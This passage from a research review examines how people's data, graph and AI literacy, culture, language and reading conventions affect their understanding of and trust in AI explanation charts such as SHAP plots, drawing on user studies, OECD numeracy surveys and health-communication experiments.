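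In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested for the illusion with SHAP explanations. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests with an AI's estimate of each borrower's risk of missing a payment. Red cells marked information that raised the estimate, and blue cells information that lowered it. Participants could load more requests or invent a borrower and see the estimate change.

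Forty people took part supervised by video call, and 107 took part online unsupervised. They repeatedly rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the features and 7 meant knowing exactly how much each value counted and how the values interacted.

| Stage | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the AI's estimates | Not asked | 4.33 |
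| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's estimates | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how well they had done | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made unsupervised participants feel that they understood the model better. But after seeing their quiz results, they rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanation. Supervised participants answered an average of 2.85 out of eight questions correctly and unsupervised participants 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guessing.

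The final drop is weak evidence of an illusion, because anyone who learns that she got five out of eight questions wrong has good reason to lower her rating, even if it was reasonable before. The drop after writing an explanation is more convincing because nobody had told participants anything new, but it was significant only in the supervised group. Unsupervised participants spent less time writing (6.7 minutes against 10.9), so they may not have tried hard enough to discover what they didn't know.

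Six supervised participants also thought aloud, which gave some idea of where their understanding went wrong. They realised that features interacted but often misjudged how much. Some remembered fragments, such as "self-employed in rural areas are high risk", and missed the effect of another feature, such as gender.

Data literacy might weaken users' illusion that they understand a model by teaching them what a complete account of it would include. It might also strengthen the illusion by giving them more technical terms to mistake for understanding. Chromik and colleagues asked participants about their practical knowledge of AI and how often they used spreadsheets, but did not report whether either made a difference.

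### Overconfidence among people who claim AI literacy

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024; journal publication 2026) examined whether AI literacy helps people judge their own performance. Participants used ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test, estimated how many they had answered correctly, and rated their AI literacy with the SNAIL questionnaire.

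In the first study, 246 people averaged 13.0 correct answers but thought they had 16.5. In the second, 245 people averaged 13.3 but estimated 17.1, despite the offer of a bonus for accurate estimates. A comparison group without AI overestimated by about as much, so ChatGPT wasn't necessarily the cause.

People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more.

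| Correlation of self-rated technical understanding with | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated score | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Actual score | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Overestimation | 0.21 | 0.20 |

They expected to do better than other people but did not. In the second study, their confidence in individual answers was also a poorer guide to which ones were right.

Aalto University's announcement of the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". That goes too far, because the correlations with AI literacy account for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Fernandes and colleagues also did not test anyone's knowledge of AI, so the correlations could arise because some people habitually rate themselves highly.

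The problems also did not involve AI explanations. Still, overconfidence could explain why participants in Collaris and colleagues' experiments who claimed AI knowledge gave higher ratings but were less accurate. Kalff and Simbeck suspected overconfidence in their own high-literacy group.

### How better understanding can lower trust

The ratings discussed so far can be too high because users overlook what they don't understand. Users can also give low ratings because they understand an explanation and dislike what it reveals. Kaufman and colleagues studied this with 818 people, most of whom were not machine learning experts. Each person saw explanations of a loan model's recommendations in seven scenarios, answered questions about them, and rated the model's trustworthiness and fairness.

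In the first part of the research, 438 people saw a model that favoured men. The researchers used five explanation tools, including SHAP, which supplied two charts. Each person saw only one kind of explanation. ELI5 lists contributions in a coloured table, Anchors gives if-then rules, and Ceteris-Paribus profiles are what-if curves. The results table shows average scores on three separate scales.

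| Explanation | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-Paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People trusted the model most when they saw the two explanations they understood least. The comparison is not a completely fair test of the what-if curves, because the quiz was about which features mattered most and these curves don't show that directly.

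People who understood the model better trusted it less because they were more likely to notice that it was unfair. Each extra point of understanding went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust, for an indirect effect of about −0.63. Once perceived bias was accounted for, the remaining direct relationship between understanding and trust was 0.05, which was not significant.

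These are correlations, so Kaufman and colleagues then ran three experiments. The first added exact values that appeared when people moved the mouse over the what-if curves. The second kept the same chart but replaced the biased model with one that approved similar shares of men and women, and of older and younger people. The third kept the biased model and compared a simple chart with a more complicated one designed to make bias less noticeable. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

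| Change | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values added | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Fairer model | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Bias made less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The last row is worrying because trust rose even though the model was as biased as before. A bank could use the same technique to get better ratings for an unfair model.

Kaufman and colleagues report that all of these effects were statistically significant, most with p-values below 0.001. But each version had only about 75 participants, and with groups of that size a difference of 0.20 standard deviations would usually have a p-value of about 0.2. The researchers may have treated each person's answers to the seven scenarios as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are. The evidence is strong that exact values improved understanding and fairly strong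 that people trusted the fairer model more. The evidence that chart design affected trust is weaker.

Self-interest was more strongly associated with trust than any of these changes were. People who thought the model would give them a loan, or would be right to refuse them, trusted it much more (by 1.26 standard deviations) and perceived less bias. The influence could run in either direction, since people who trust a model may be more likely to expect a good decision from it.

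Kaufman and colleagues did not test data, graph or AI literacy. They asked participants only how familiar they were with machine learning and don't report whether familiarity changed the results. If literate users are quicker to notice that a model relies on sex, an explanation of a biased model should lower their trust more than other people's. Literacy would then moderate the effect of the explanation, but a researcher who expected literate users to give higher ratings might conclude that the explanation had not worked for them.

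A low trust rating for a model can be a sign that the explanation succeeded. Suppose a chart explaining an applicant's score shows that being a woman took 12 points off it. If she then gives the model the lowest possible rating for trust, she has learned something important from the explanation. She might still rate the explanation itself as very useful.

Users can give a low rating without understanding the explanation. A confusing chart can lower their trust, and some participants thought even the fairer model was discriminatory just because its inputs included sex and age. To interpret a rating, researchers need to know how well the user understood the explanation and whether the model deserved trust.

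### The case for ratings

Ratings contain some information about understanding. They tended to rise with correct answers in studies by both Kaufman and colleagues and Collaris and colleagues. *Right, No Matter Why* states more broadly that the subjective and objective qualities of explanations generally go together. Gaissmaier and colleagues' results are an exception, and *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* cites earlier research in which subjective measures did not predict how well people made decisions with an AI.

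When users give their ratings may explain some of the disagreement. In Chromik and colleagues' study, how far people lowered their ratings after seeing their quiz results depended on how many questions they had got right. A rating given after a test is therefore probably better informed than one given after a few minutes of browsing. The user's knowledge also matters. Shymanski and colleagues cite a review that considers satisfaction ratings more useful when they come from experts, because laypeople's satisfaction may not reflect an explanation's quality. This supports giving more weight to data-literate users' ratings, if researchers have tested their literacy.

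Ratings can also reveal what to fix in a chart when a quiz score alone would not. When Kaufman and colleagues asked which parts of a chart helped people understand the model, 52 participants named the base value as the least helpful and 16 named it as the most helpful.

How people feel about an explanation can affect what they do. Kühl and colleagues' participants, for example, followed the AI more closely if they felt they understood it. An applicant who finds her explanation useless may also be more likely to complain or switch banks, but single-session experiments can't show whether ratings predict complaints or long-term use.

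## How interpretation differs across populations and cultures

Groups of people can read the same explanation chart differently because they differ in skill or have learned different conventions. Adding contributions of +0.20 and −0.15 is a skill, and a test can score it because the answer is +0.05 everywhere. Reading direction is a convention, so an applicant who learned to read charts from right to left may misread her bank's left-to-right chart without being any less skilled at reading charts than the person who designed it.

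Differences in language or culture can look like differences in data literacy on a test. If every question is in English and every chart runs from left to right, a low score could come from weak chart reading, limited English or unfamiliar layouts.

### Numeracy between and within countries

The best international figures on numeracy come from the Survey of Adult Skills, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs about once a decade. The latest round, in 2022–23, covered people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies and scored them from 0 to 500. The table takes its averages from the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* and its shares of low-skilled adults from the OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* It includes several countries where studies described in earlier sections took place.

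| Country | Average numeracy | Adults with low literacy or numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 294 | 15% |
| Japan | 291 | 13% |
| Germany | 273 | 26% |
| England | 268 | 24% |
| OECD average | 263 | 31% |
| South Korea | 253 | 37% |
| Spain | 250 | 37% |
| United States | 249 | 37% |
| Chile | 214 | 61% |

Finland and Chile are 80 points apart, but differences within countries are larger. In the average country, the 90th percentile score is 144 points higher than the 10th percentile score. In the United States the gap is more than 160 points.

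A person's country is a weak predictor of their numeracy. Suppose scores in Finland and the United States both follow a bell curve with the OECD's standard deviation of 58 points. A randomly chosen American would outscore a randomly chosen Finn about 29% of the time, even though the Finnish average is 45 points higher. When every country is weighted equally, differences between national averages account for only about 9% of the variation in adults' scores.

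Numeracy can differ more by parents' education than by country. Adults with at least one university-educated parent scored 49 points higher in numeracy than adults whose parents had not finished upper secondary school. That gap is slightly larger than the one between Finland and the United States.

About a quarter of adults in the average OECD country score at or below Level 1 in numeracy. According to the OECD's *Adult numeracy skills*, people at Level 1 can find single pieces of information in a table or chart but may struggle with tasks that take several steps. Given a bar chart explaining a loan applicant's score, they could probably find the longest bar but might have trouble working out how the bars add up to the score. Only 14% of adults reach Level 4 or 5, where people can interpret complex graphs and critically evaluate statistical claims. The survey doesn't include AI explanations,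 so these figures are only a rough guide to how many people could read one.

Even these figures mix skill with language. Some people didn't speak the assessment language well enough to take the full test, so interviewers gave them a short questionnaire in one of 43 languages, and the OECD estimated their skills from their background. Almost all of them were placed near the bottom of the scale, although 31% had education beyond secondary school. Across the OECD, 31% of adults have low skills, and this group accounts for 1.6 of those percentage points. In Denmark, the total is 20%, and the group accounts for 5.2 points. An engineer who has just moved to Copenhagen could be counted as low-skilled and still read a Danish bank's chart easily if someone translated the labels.

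### Chart reading in the United States and Germany

Reading a chart takes more than numeracy. Rice, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Real-World Understanding of Patterns in Data Graphics*, tested chart reading directly in a sample of 3,176 people chosen to represent American adults. Each person saw the same data on older people's living arrangements as a stacked bar chart, a line chart or a diverging stacked bar chart, whose bars extend both ways from a central line.

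Participants first picked which of five statements the chart supported, such as that most men in their seventies live with other people. They then estimated four values, and an answer within five percentage points counted as correct. The table shows how the odds of a correct answer differed between groups after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics.

| Comparison | Judging statements | Estimating values |
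|---|---|---|
| Postgraduate education, compared with no high school diploma | 19% higher | 31% higher |
| Aged 60 or over, compared with 18 to 29 | 9% lower | 21% lower |
| Income of at least $100,000, compared with under $30,000 | No clear difference | 31% higher |
| Line chart, compared with stacked bars | 7% lower | 32% higher |

These differences are modest. If someone without a high school diploma had a 60% chance of judging a statement correctly, a similar person with a postgraduate education, whose odds are 19% higher, would have a 64% chance. Rice and colleagues describe age as non-significant for the statements, but their estimates for people aged 45 and over are clearly lower than those for the youngest group.

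No chart was best for everything. The line chart helped people read values, probably because it was the only one with grid lines and percentage labels, but it made the statements slightly harder to judge.

Differences in effort account for part of the gap between education groups. The researchers counted anyone who averaged less than five seconds a question as rushing. They found that 686 people rushed through the statements and 141 through the values, even though the values came later, when people should have been more tired. Less educated participants rushed more often. Rice and colleagues suspect that these participants found the statements frustrating or didn't know how to approach them.

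The scoring also penalised people who gave up. An unticked statement counted as judged false, so someone who ticked nothing got the two false statements right and the three true ones wrong. More educated people did better mainly on the true statements, which may be because they read the chart better or because they were more willing to keep going. An applicant who gives up on her bank's chart is no better informed than one who misreads it, but she needs different help.

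Graph literacy can also be similar across countries. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2011), in *Graph Literacy*, gave the 13-question Graph Literacy Scale to representative national samples of people aged 25 to 69. The 495 Germans averaged 9.4 correct answers and the 492 Americans averaged 9.3. The standard deviation was 2.6 in Germany and 2.9 in the United States, so scores varied far more within each country than between the two. In both countries, about a third of people had low graph literacy and low numeracy.

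The same two researchers found a larger difference when they tested numeracy. *Collective Statistical Illiteracy*, a commentary on that research, reports that 46% of Germans but only 24% of Americans could express 1 in 1,000 as a percentage. This was the hardest question in the test, so it probably exaggerates the overall gap. Still, two populations can read graphs equally well but differ in how well they handle the numbers on them.

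National averages can also hide groups that find graphs much harder to read. *Graph literacy matters* tested 436 people on Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. About 86% had no bachelor's degree. The whole group averaged 1.47 out of 4 on the Short Graph Literacy Scale, compared with 2.46 among Xuan and colleagues' participants in the UK.

Participants also answered three questions about each of three displays of the same kind of medical risk. They averaged 1.91 correct answers with a table, 1.85 with a bar graph and 1.80 with an icon array, which shows a risk as a grid of symbols with the affected people marked. The difference between tables and icon arrays was statistically significant but very small. Tables were also the most popular format (39%), just ahead of bar graphs (38%). The formats ranked in the same order on average score and popularity,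 but this doesn't show that individuals preferred the format they understood best.

Even this study probably missed the people who struggle most, because all the participants belonged to an online survey panel and felt comfortable completing a survey in English. The sample was also 82% women, so it doesn't represent everyone on Medicaid.

Gaissmaier and colleagues note that their Spanish students scored 81% on graph literacy, compared with about 72% in the German and American national samples. The researchers expect graph literacy to make a bigger difference to how well people understand graphs in the general population than it did among these students.

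### Reading direction

Explanation charts often use direction to show whether a feature raised or lowered the model's score. On a waterfall plot, for example, a bar that extends to the right shows an increase. People who read from right to left, as in Arabic or Hebrew, might expect the reverse.

For *Designing Within the Lines*, Alebri, Rakotondravony and colleagues (2026) made charts from Arabic data with seven popular tools, including Excel, Tableau and Google Sheets. None of the tools mirrored charts by default. Most offered some mirroring, but Google Sheets could reverse only the horizontal axis and Power BI could move only the vertical axis.

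The researchers also interviewed 11 Arabic-speaking journalists, designers and data analysts, who disagreed about whether to mirror charts. Some wanted the chart to run in the same direction as the text, and one compared it to an Arabic book, which opens from the right. Others had learned at school that axes run from left to right and expected a mirrored chart to confuse people. A data analyst thought designers could safely reverse an axis of categories but not one of quantities, because reversing quantities would contradict the coordinate system people know from mathematics.

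People who share a language don't necessarily share a convention for charts, and this seems to be true of Hebrew. *Towards the Right Direction in BiDirectional User Interfaces* (2021) lists left to right as the preferred direction for bar charts in Hebrew interfaces, which is also how people in Israel draw axes in mathematics. If a bank automatically flipped its charts for everyone who chose Hebrew or Arabic, some of them could mistake a harmful feature for a helpful one.

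These habits also seem easy to change, at least early in life. Alebri and colleagues cite an experiment in which children who could not yet read tended to count in different directions depending on whether their culture reads left to right or right to left. A short session of reading with an adult could temporarily reverse the direction.

There is less evidence about how direction affects adults' understanding of charts. Alebri and colleagues interviewed people who make charts, not people who read them, and noticed that some judged their audience's habits by their own. *The Effectiveness of Business Process Visualisations* (2025), a review of research on workflow diagrams, notes that researchers had assumed people prefer diagrams that flow from left to right but found no evidence for it.

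Software can cause problems that look like a lack of skill. When Alebri and colleagues entered the numerals common in much of the Arab world (١, ٢, ٣), Tableau and Power BI treated them as text, and Google Sheets converted them to 1, 2 and 3 without telling the user. Someone who struggles with the resulting mixture of Arabic text and Western numerals may be able to read the chart the designer intended.

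### Colour

Many explanation charts use colour as well as direction to distinguish features that raise a prediction from those that lower it. In the force plots described earlier, red marks contributions that raise the score. Stock charts in mainland China also use red for rising prices, while American ones usually use it for falling prices. A Chinese investor might therefore find a force plot's colours more natural than an American investor would, even if both are equally skilled.

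Broad regional labels are a poor guide to what colours mean to people. *The Effectiveness of Business Process Visualisations* cites research in which people from Asian and Western cultures perceived colour coding differently. But *Affective Color Scales for Colormap Data Visualizations* (2025) describes a study that found differences within Asia. A colour's lightness influenced the emotions that Thai participants associated with it more strongly than it did for participants from Hong Kong and Japan. Other studies have found colour associations that many cultures share.

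An emotional association with a colour doesn't necessarily make people misread a chart. Someone who dislikes red may still use the legend correctly, in which case the colour would affect her rating of the chart but not her understanding. To find out which it affects, researchers would need to vary the colours and ask people to rate the chart and to say what it shows.

*A Critical Reflection on the Values and Assumptions in Data Visualization* (2026) discusses evidence that some perceptual effects may be learned and specific to a culture. If so, a chart default that suits the people in the experiments behind it may not suit everyone. Designers often assume that everyone perceives charts in the same way, and the paper points out that popular software builds this assumption into its defaults. Tableau, for instance, recommends charts partly by ranking how accurately people perceive different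 marks.

### Familiar charts and personal experience

People who struggle with an unfamiliar kind of chart may lack practice more than ability. In a Pew Research Center survey, about six in ten American adults could read a scatterplot, which surprised an expert Pew consulted, who had expected fewer. He attributed the result to exposure, as scatterplots have spread from textbooks to newspapers and websites. SHAP force plots rarely appear in the news, so even people who read ordinary charts well may need time to learn them.

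Familiarity is only one consideration, as icon arrays show. *Graph literacy matters* cites an earlier study in which about 77% of women with lower incomes and less education found icon arrays confusing. Yet icon arrays helped many people with low numeracy in an experiment described in *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* (Garcia-Retamero, Okan and Cokely, 2012).

In national samples, 513 Americans and 534 Germans read about an imaginary heart drug. In one version, 80 of 800 people who did not take the drug died, compared with 5 of 100 people who took it. The drug halves the risk, from 10% to 5%. But someone who looks only at the number of deaths sees a fall from 80 to 5, or 94%. Of the people with low numeracy, 71% overestimated the benefit, compared with 25% of those with high numeracy.

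When the two groups of patients differed in size, 74% of less numerate participants got the answer wrong from numbers alone, but only 42% did when they also saw icon arrays. The error rate among more numerate participants fell from 26% to 15%. Icon arrays helped because they made the sizes of the two groups visible. The questions for Medicaid participants depended more on finding and comparing percentages, which a table gives directly. Whether a chart helps or hinders a population can therefore depend on the task.

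People's experiences can also shape their attitudes to charts. In *Data is Personal*, Peck and colleagues interviewed people in rural Pennsylvania about data visualizations. *Lost in Translation* (Arunkumar, Padilla and Bryan, 2025) cites that research as evidence of this influence and of how a one-size-fits-all approach can overlook some groups. People can dismiss a chart they understand. For example, a farmer may fully understand a chart of national loan refusals but dismiss it because it has no information about farms.

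### Language

Translating an explanation can change how well people understand it, even if their numeracy stays the same. Garcia-Retamero and colleagues describe an experiment in which 96 Polish immigrants to the United Kingdom answered questions about an imaginary heart drug in either Polish or English. When the groups of patients differed in size, people who read the information in English made more errors from looking only at the number of deaths than those who read it in Polish. Adding icon arrays reduced these errors, and helped more in English than in Polish.

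Random assignment should have made the Polish and English readers otherwise similar, so this is good evidence that language itself mattered. But the sample was small, averaging only 24 people for each combination of language and format.

Language can also make people's preferences diverge from their understanding. Arunkumar and colleagues studied computer science undergraduates at two universities. After exclusions, 507 students in the United Arab Emirates saw charts in English and Arabic, and 516 in India saw charts in English and Tamil. The researchers varied how much text accompanied each chart, from none to a full written account of the data. Students ranked the versions and judged which of five conclusions were true.

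The students answered most accurately with full text in all three languages. In Arabic and Tamil, it was also their favourite version. In English, they preferred a chart with a title and three annotations, even though they understood it less well, and they ranked full text first less often than any other version.

The Arabic and Tamil speakers had similar preferences even though Arabic is written right to left and Tamil left to right. The researchers did not mirror any charts, so the study can't show whether direction matters. The similarity may come from something else the two groups shared, such as studying computer science in English. Students who usually thought about technical matters in English liked annotations in their other language less, although this was less true of those who often switched languages while thinking.

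Two features of the design limit what the results show about explanations for ordinary users. The researchers wrote three of the five conclusions to match the annotations, which probably favored versions with more text. They also excluded anyone who scored below 50% on the Short Graph Literacy Scale, a cutoff that would have ruled out the average Medicaid participant in *Graph literacy matters*.

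### Whom explanation researchers study

Most research on AI explanations involves a narrower range of people than its conclusions suggest. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviewed 206 studies, published between January 2012 and July 2022, that asked people about explanations of AI decisions. The review examined where participants came from and how broadly researchers generalized their findings.

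Nearly half of the studies (99) did not report participants' country or region. Of the 107 that did, 53 included people from the United States, 13 from the United Kingdom and 12 from Germany. Peters and Carman classified countries as WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) or non-WEIRD. WEIRD countries have about 12% of the world's population.

The researchers then checked whether each study limited its conclusions to the kind of people it had tested. A sentence such as "users prefer X" counted as a broad conclusion, while "our participants preferred X" did not.

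| Participants' countries | Studies | Studies with a broad conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Only WEIRD | 87 | 63 (72%) |
| Only non-WEIRD | 9 | 5 (56%) |
| Both | 11 | 7 (64%) |
| Total | 107 | 75 (70%) |

Studies with broader conclusions did not have significantly more diverse samples. Of the 75 studies with a broad conclusion, 56 had recruited people from a single country or region. In 193 of all 206 studies, the researchers showed no awareness that culture might affect whether their findings applied elsewhere. Peters and Carman also examined 34 literature reviews, and only two commented on the lack of diversity in samples or on the need to report participants' backgrounds.

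The evidence about sampling is stronger than the evidence about overgeneralisation. A study counted as having a broad conclusion if it contained a single broad sentence, even if its researchers were careful everywhere else. "Users prefer X" is a common way to summarise results, and many readers will understand that it refers to the users in the study. Some broad conclusions may also be true. Peters and Carman accept that researchers can have good reasons to generalise from Western participants, but they found that researchers rarely gave any.

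Country is a crude way to classify people. Americans on Medicaid who find graphs difficult count as WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), while computer science students at an English-language university in the Emirates do not. A researcher could recruit students in five countries and still learn little about people with less schooling.

Studies of people outside rich Western countries were scarce when Peters and Carman wrote. They cite a 2022 review by Okolo and colleagues that found only three papers on explainable AI research with communities in the Global South. Rehman's survey in South Korea adds evidence from outside the West, but it had no comparison group in another country.

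### From cultural psychology to AI explanations

Peters and Carman argue that culture could affect which AI explanations satisfy people. They start from studies in the 1980s and 1990s of how people explain one another's behaviour. Americans tended to explain someone's actions by internal factors such as beliefs and character, while participants from India, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and China gave more weight to external factors such as social norms and economic circumstances. For example, an observer who favours internal explanations might say that a nurse helps a patient because she is kind, while one who favours external explanations might say that she does so because it is her job.

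Peters and Carman apply this distinction to AI, calling an explanation internalist if it describes what happened inside the model, as feature importance does, and externalist if it refers to things like the system's task or social rules. About 89% of the studies they reviewed tested internalist explanations, and only seven of the 206 considered external factors like those that people in collectivist cultures often mention. If people in those cultures also want external explanations from AI, the usual methods may leave them dissatisfied.

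This hypothesis is reasonable, but each inference from nurses to loan models could be wrong. People may not explain a machine's behaviour as they would a person's. Someone who attributes a neighbour's actions to social duty might still expect a computer to follow its internal rules. Peters and Carman acknowledge that they had no data on whether people in different cultures respond differently to the two kinds of AI explanation, and none of the 206 studies had tested this.

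It is also unclear which side of the distinction a feature importance chart falls on. The refused applicant's chart describes how the model works internally, but by listing her late payments and existing loans, which are facts about her circumstances. A reader who prefers situational explanations might find it satisfying.

Changing an explanation from internalist to externalist can also change how much information it gives. In one of Peters and Carman's examples, a learning app called Wiski recommends an exercise. The internalist explanation is that Wiski "thinks" the user's level matches the exercise, and the externalist one is that the exercise suited most other users at the same level. The externalist version shows users the evidence behind the recommendation, which people in any culture might appreciate. To test the cultural hypothesis fairly, researchers would need two versions with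 equally useful information.

Even a real difference between countries would be a poor basis for choosing which explanation to give one person. Suppose the preference for external explanations is, on average, half a standard deviation stronger in country A than in country B. A randomly chosen person from country B would still have a stronger preference than a randomly chosen person from country A about 36% of the time. Peters and Carman warn against stereotyping users in this way and point out that people within a country vary a great deal.

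Cross-country comparisons also make it hard to isolate culture. Imagine that researchers show the bank's chart to community health workers in rural India and university students in the United States, and the students rate it higher. The difference could have several sources:

difference in ratings = culture + schooling + language + experience of AI + habits in using rating scales

Comparing two groups' ratings shows the total difference but not how much of it comes from each factor, such as culture or schooling. The effect of schooling alone could be large enough to be mistaken for a cultural difference. If each extra correct answer on the four-question graph literacy test raised ratings by 0.3 points in both countries, and culture had no effect, a group averaging 2.46 on the test would still give ratings about 0.3 points higher than a group averaging 1.47. Those are the averages for Xuan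 and colleagues' British participants and the Americans on Medicaid, so a literacy gap this large can appear between two Western samples.

Matching people by their qualifications would only partly solve this problem, because the same qualification can represent different levels of skill. In the OECD survey, Finns who had finished upper secondary school but not university scored higher in literacy, on average, than university graduates did in 19 of the 31 countries and economies. Researchers who want to compare groups with equal skills need to test those skills.

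Peters and Carman recommend recording participants' nationality, ethnic background, country of residence and home language, measuring the relevant cultural attitude, then using regression to find which of these best predicts their responses. This would be more informative than comparing countries, especially for people such as immigrants, who combine these characteristics in different ways. But regression can't separate two characteristics that almost always occur together in the sample. If every Indian participant is a health worker and every American is a student, no statistical adjustment can distinguish the effect of nationality from that of occupation.

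Random assignment can settle some of these questions. Researchers can randomly give people in each country a chart with or without an explanation and compare the gains, which removes the effect of any general habit of giving high or low ratings. They can also assign the language at random, as in the experiment with Polish immigrants. They can't assign culture or schooling, so they would still need to test literacy and recruit people with a range of education in each country. Comparing gains between two countries tests moderation, so it needs a large sample.

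Peters and Carman's hypothesis is mainly about satisfaction and trust, so even strong support for it wouldn't show whether people in different cultures understand explanations equally well. For example, a feature importance chart doesn't show how a higher income would change an applicant's score. How often people assume that it does could vary, and may depend as much on their schooling and experience with similar charts as on their culture.

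## Matching the form of an explanation to the reader

Literacy-aware design means choosing or adapting an explanation's form to suit what its readers can interpret. It often relies on the matching hypothesis, the idea that less literate readers do better with simple categories, icons or text, and more literate readers with detailed charts. For example, a bank might send a refused applicant who struggles with graphs a red light next to "payment history", and send one who reads charts easily a waterfall plot showing each factor's contribution to the decision.

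To do this, the bank would have to estimate each applicant's data literacy, choose a form of explanation for her and check that she understood it, and it could make a mistake at any of these steps.

| Step | What the bank could do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate literacy | Test applicants, ask them to rate themselves or infer their literacy from their behaviour | The bank misjudges the applicant |
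| Choose a form | Give her a traffic light, a sentence or a detailed chart | The "simple" form is no easier to read, or it leaves out something she needs |
| Check the result | Quiz her or ask for a rating | She gives the explanation a high rating but misunderstands it |

Researchers in health communication have tested the matching hypothesis the longest. Their studies don't concern AI, and a patient reading about a drug's risks has a different task from an applicant reading about a model, but both have to draw conclusions from numbers that someone else chose to show them.

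### Icon arrays and graph literacy

Garcia-Retamero and colleagues describe an experiment by Okan and colleagues with 168 undergraduates in Spain. As in the heart drug experiment described earlier, the students estimated how much an imaginary drug reduced the risk of death. Half of them saw only numbers, and the other half also saw icon arrays. The table shows how many estimates were correct.

| Graph literacy | Numbers only | Numbers and icon arrays |
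|---|---|---|
| Lower | 48% | 64% |
| Higher | 51% | 87% |

Graph literacy moderated the benefit of icon arrays, which helped the more graph-literate students significantly more. But icon arrays were better for both groups, so giving them to everyone would work just as well as testing people first and matching the format to their graph literacy. The "lower" group was also not very low, since the dividing line was 10 out of 13 on the Graph Literacy Scale, above the national averages in Germany and the United States.

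Matching is worthwhile only if the best form differs between groups:

gain from matching = average score when each group gets its own best form − average score when everyone gets the best single form

In Okan and colleagues' experiment, the gain from matching is zero. The painkiller experiment by Gaissmaier and colleagues, described earlier, is a better case for matching. Students with lower graph literacy did about ten points better with numbers, while the others did about seven points better with graphs. If half of all readers belong to each group, the average would be 73.3% with numbers for everyone, 72.1% with graphs for everyone and 76.8% with matching, a gain of about 3.5 percentage points over giving everyone numbers.

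Even that small gain depends on the more literate students doing better with graphs than with numbers, a difference that could be due to chance. If they actually do equally well with both formats, giving everyone numbers would work as well as matching.

A designer would also have to decide which kind of literacy to match. Icon arrays were most helpful to people with high graph literacy in Okan and colleagues' experiment, but to people with low numeracy in the national samples described earlier. The matching hypothesis makes no clear prediction for someone with low graph literacy and low numeracy.

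### Traffic lights, gradients and text

Shaffer, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested the matching hypothesis directly in *The effect of adding visual summaries to data visualizations on patient judgments*. Their team had already designed a graph that smooths out the noise in home blood pressure readings. In earlier research, the graph helped people with high graph literacy most, and people with the lowest graph literacy still couldn't tell controlled from uncontrolled blood pressure. The researchers hoped that a summary above the graph would help.

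Shaffer and colleagues recruited 117 people with high blood pressure, who each judged 12 graphs of imaginary patients' blood pressure. The summary accompanying each graph was a short text stating whether the patient's average was above the goal, a traffic light with three colours, or a gradient from green to red with five labelled ranges. The researchers predicted that the traffic light would suit people with low graph literacy and that the more precise gradient would suit people with high graph literacy. The table shows how strongly participants agreed, on a scale from 0 to 100, that a patient's blood pressure was well controlled.

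| Summary | Controlled patients | Uncontrolled patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 73.2 | 36.3 | 36.9 |
| Traffic light | 74.0 | 35.8 | 38.2 |
| Gradient | 71.6 | 36.1 | 35.5 |

People told the two kinds of patient apart about equally well with every summary, and graph literacy did not change which summary worked best. One likely reason is that even the plain text included the answer to the main question, so nobody had to work it out from the graph.

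The study could have missed a modest benefit from matching. It used the four-item Short Graph Literacy Scale, and 89 of the 117 participants scored 2 or 3, which left few people at either end of the scale. Shaffer and colleagues also chose their sample size to detect differences between displays, and detecting whether those differences depend on graph literacy usually takes far more people.

A Dutch study likewise found no format that suited less literate readers better. In *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70*, Van Strien-Knippenberg, Timmermans and colleagues (2024) showed 219 women who had never had breast cancer the survival rates for three options after breast cancer surgery. The women saw the rates in a text block, a bar graph or an icon array. They answered three questions about which option was best or worst and four about exact numbers.

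| Format | All comparisons right | All exact numbers right |
|---|---|---|
| Text block | 84.4% | 41.6% |
| Bar graph | 83.6% | 36.4% |
| Icon array | 81.6% | 29.9% |

None of the differences between formats was significant, and the effect of format did not depend on health literacy. Women with higher health literacy did better on the comparisons whichever format they saw. The researchers had expected pictures to help women with lower health literacy most. They suggest that their text block was already so well organised that pictures added little, and readers did not have to interpret a legend to use it.

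The comparison questions were too easy to distinguish well between the formats, since more than 80% of women answered them all correctly. Van Strien-Knippenberg and colleagues also measured health literacy, which is not the same as graph literacy, using three self-ratings, including how often the women had help reading hospital materials.

In a second experiment, 282 other women also saw information about side effects, in one of five formats. Again, no format improved understanding for either group. But one format, a chart, showed how common the side effects were without describing them, and less literate women who saw it felt better informed than more literate women who did (4.40 against 3.89 out of 5). This was one significant result among many outcomes, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, matching can fail at the last step, because a hospital that relied on ratings might choose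 this chart for less literate patients even though it didn't improve their understanding.

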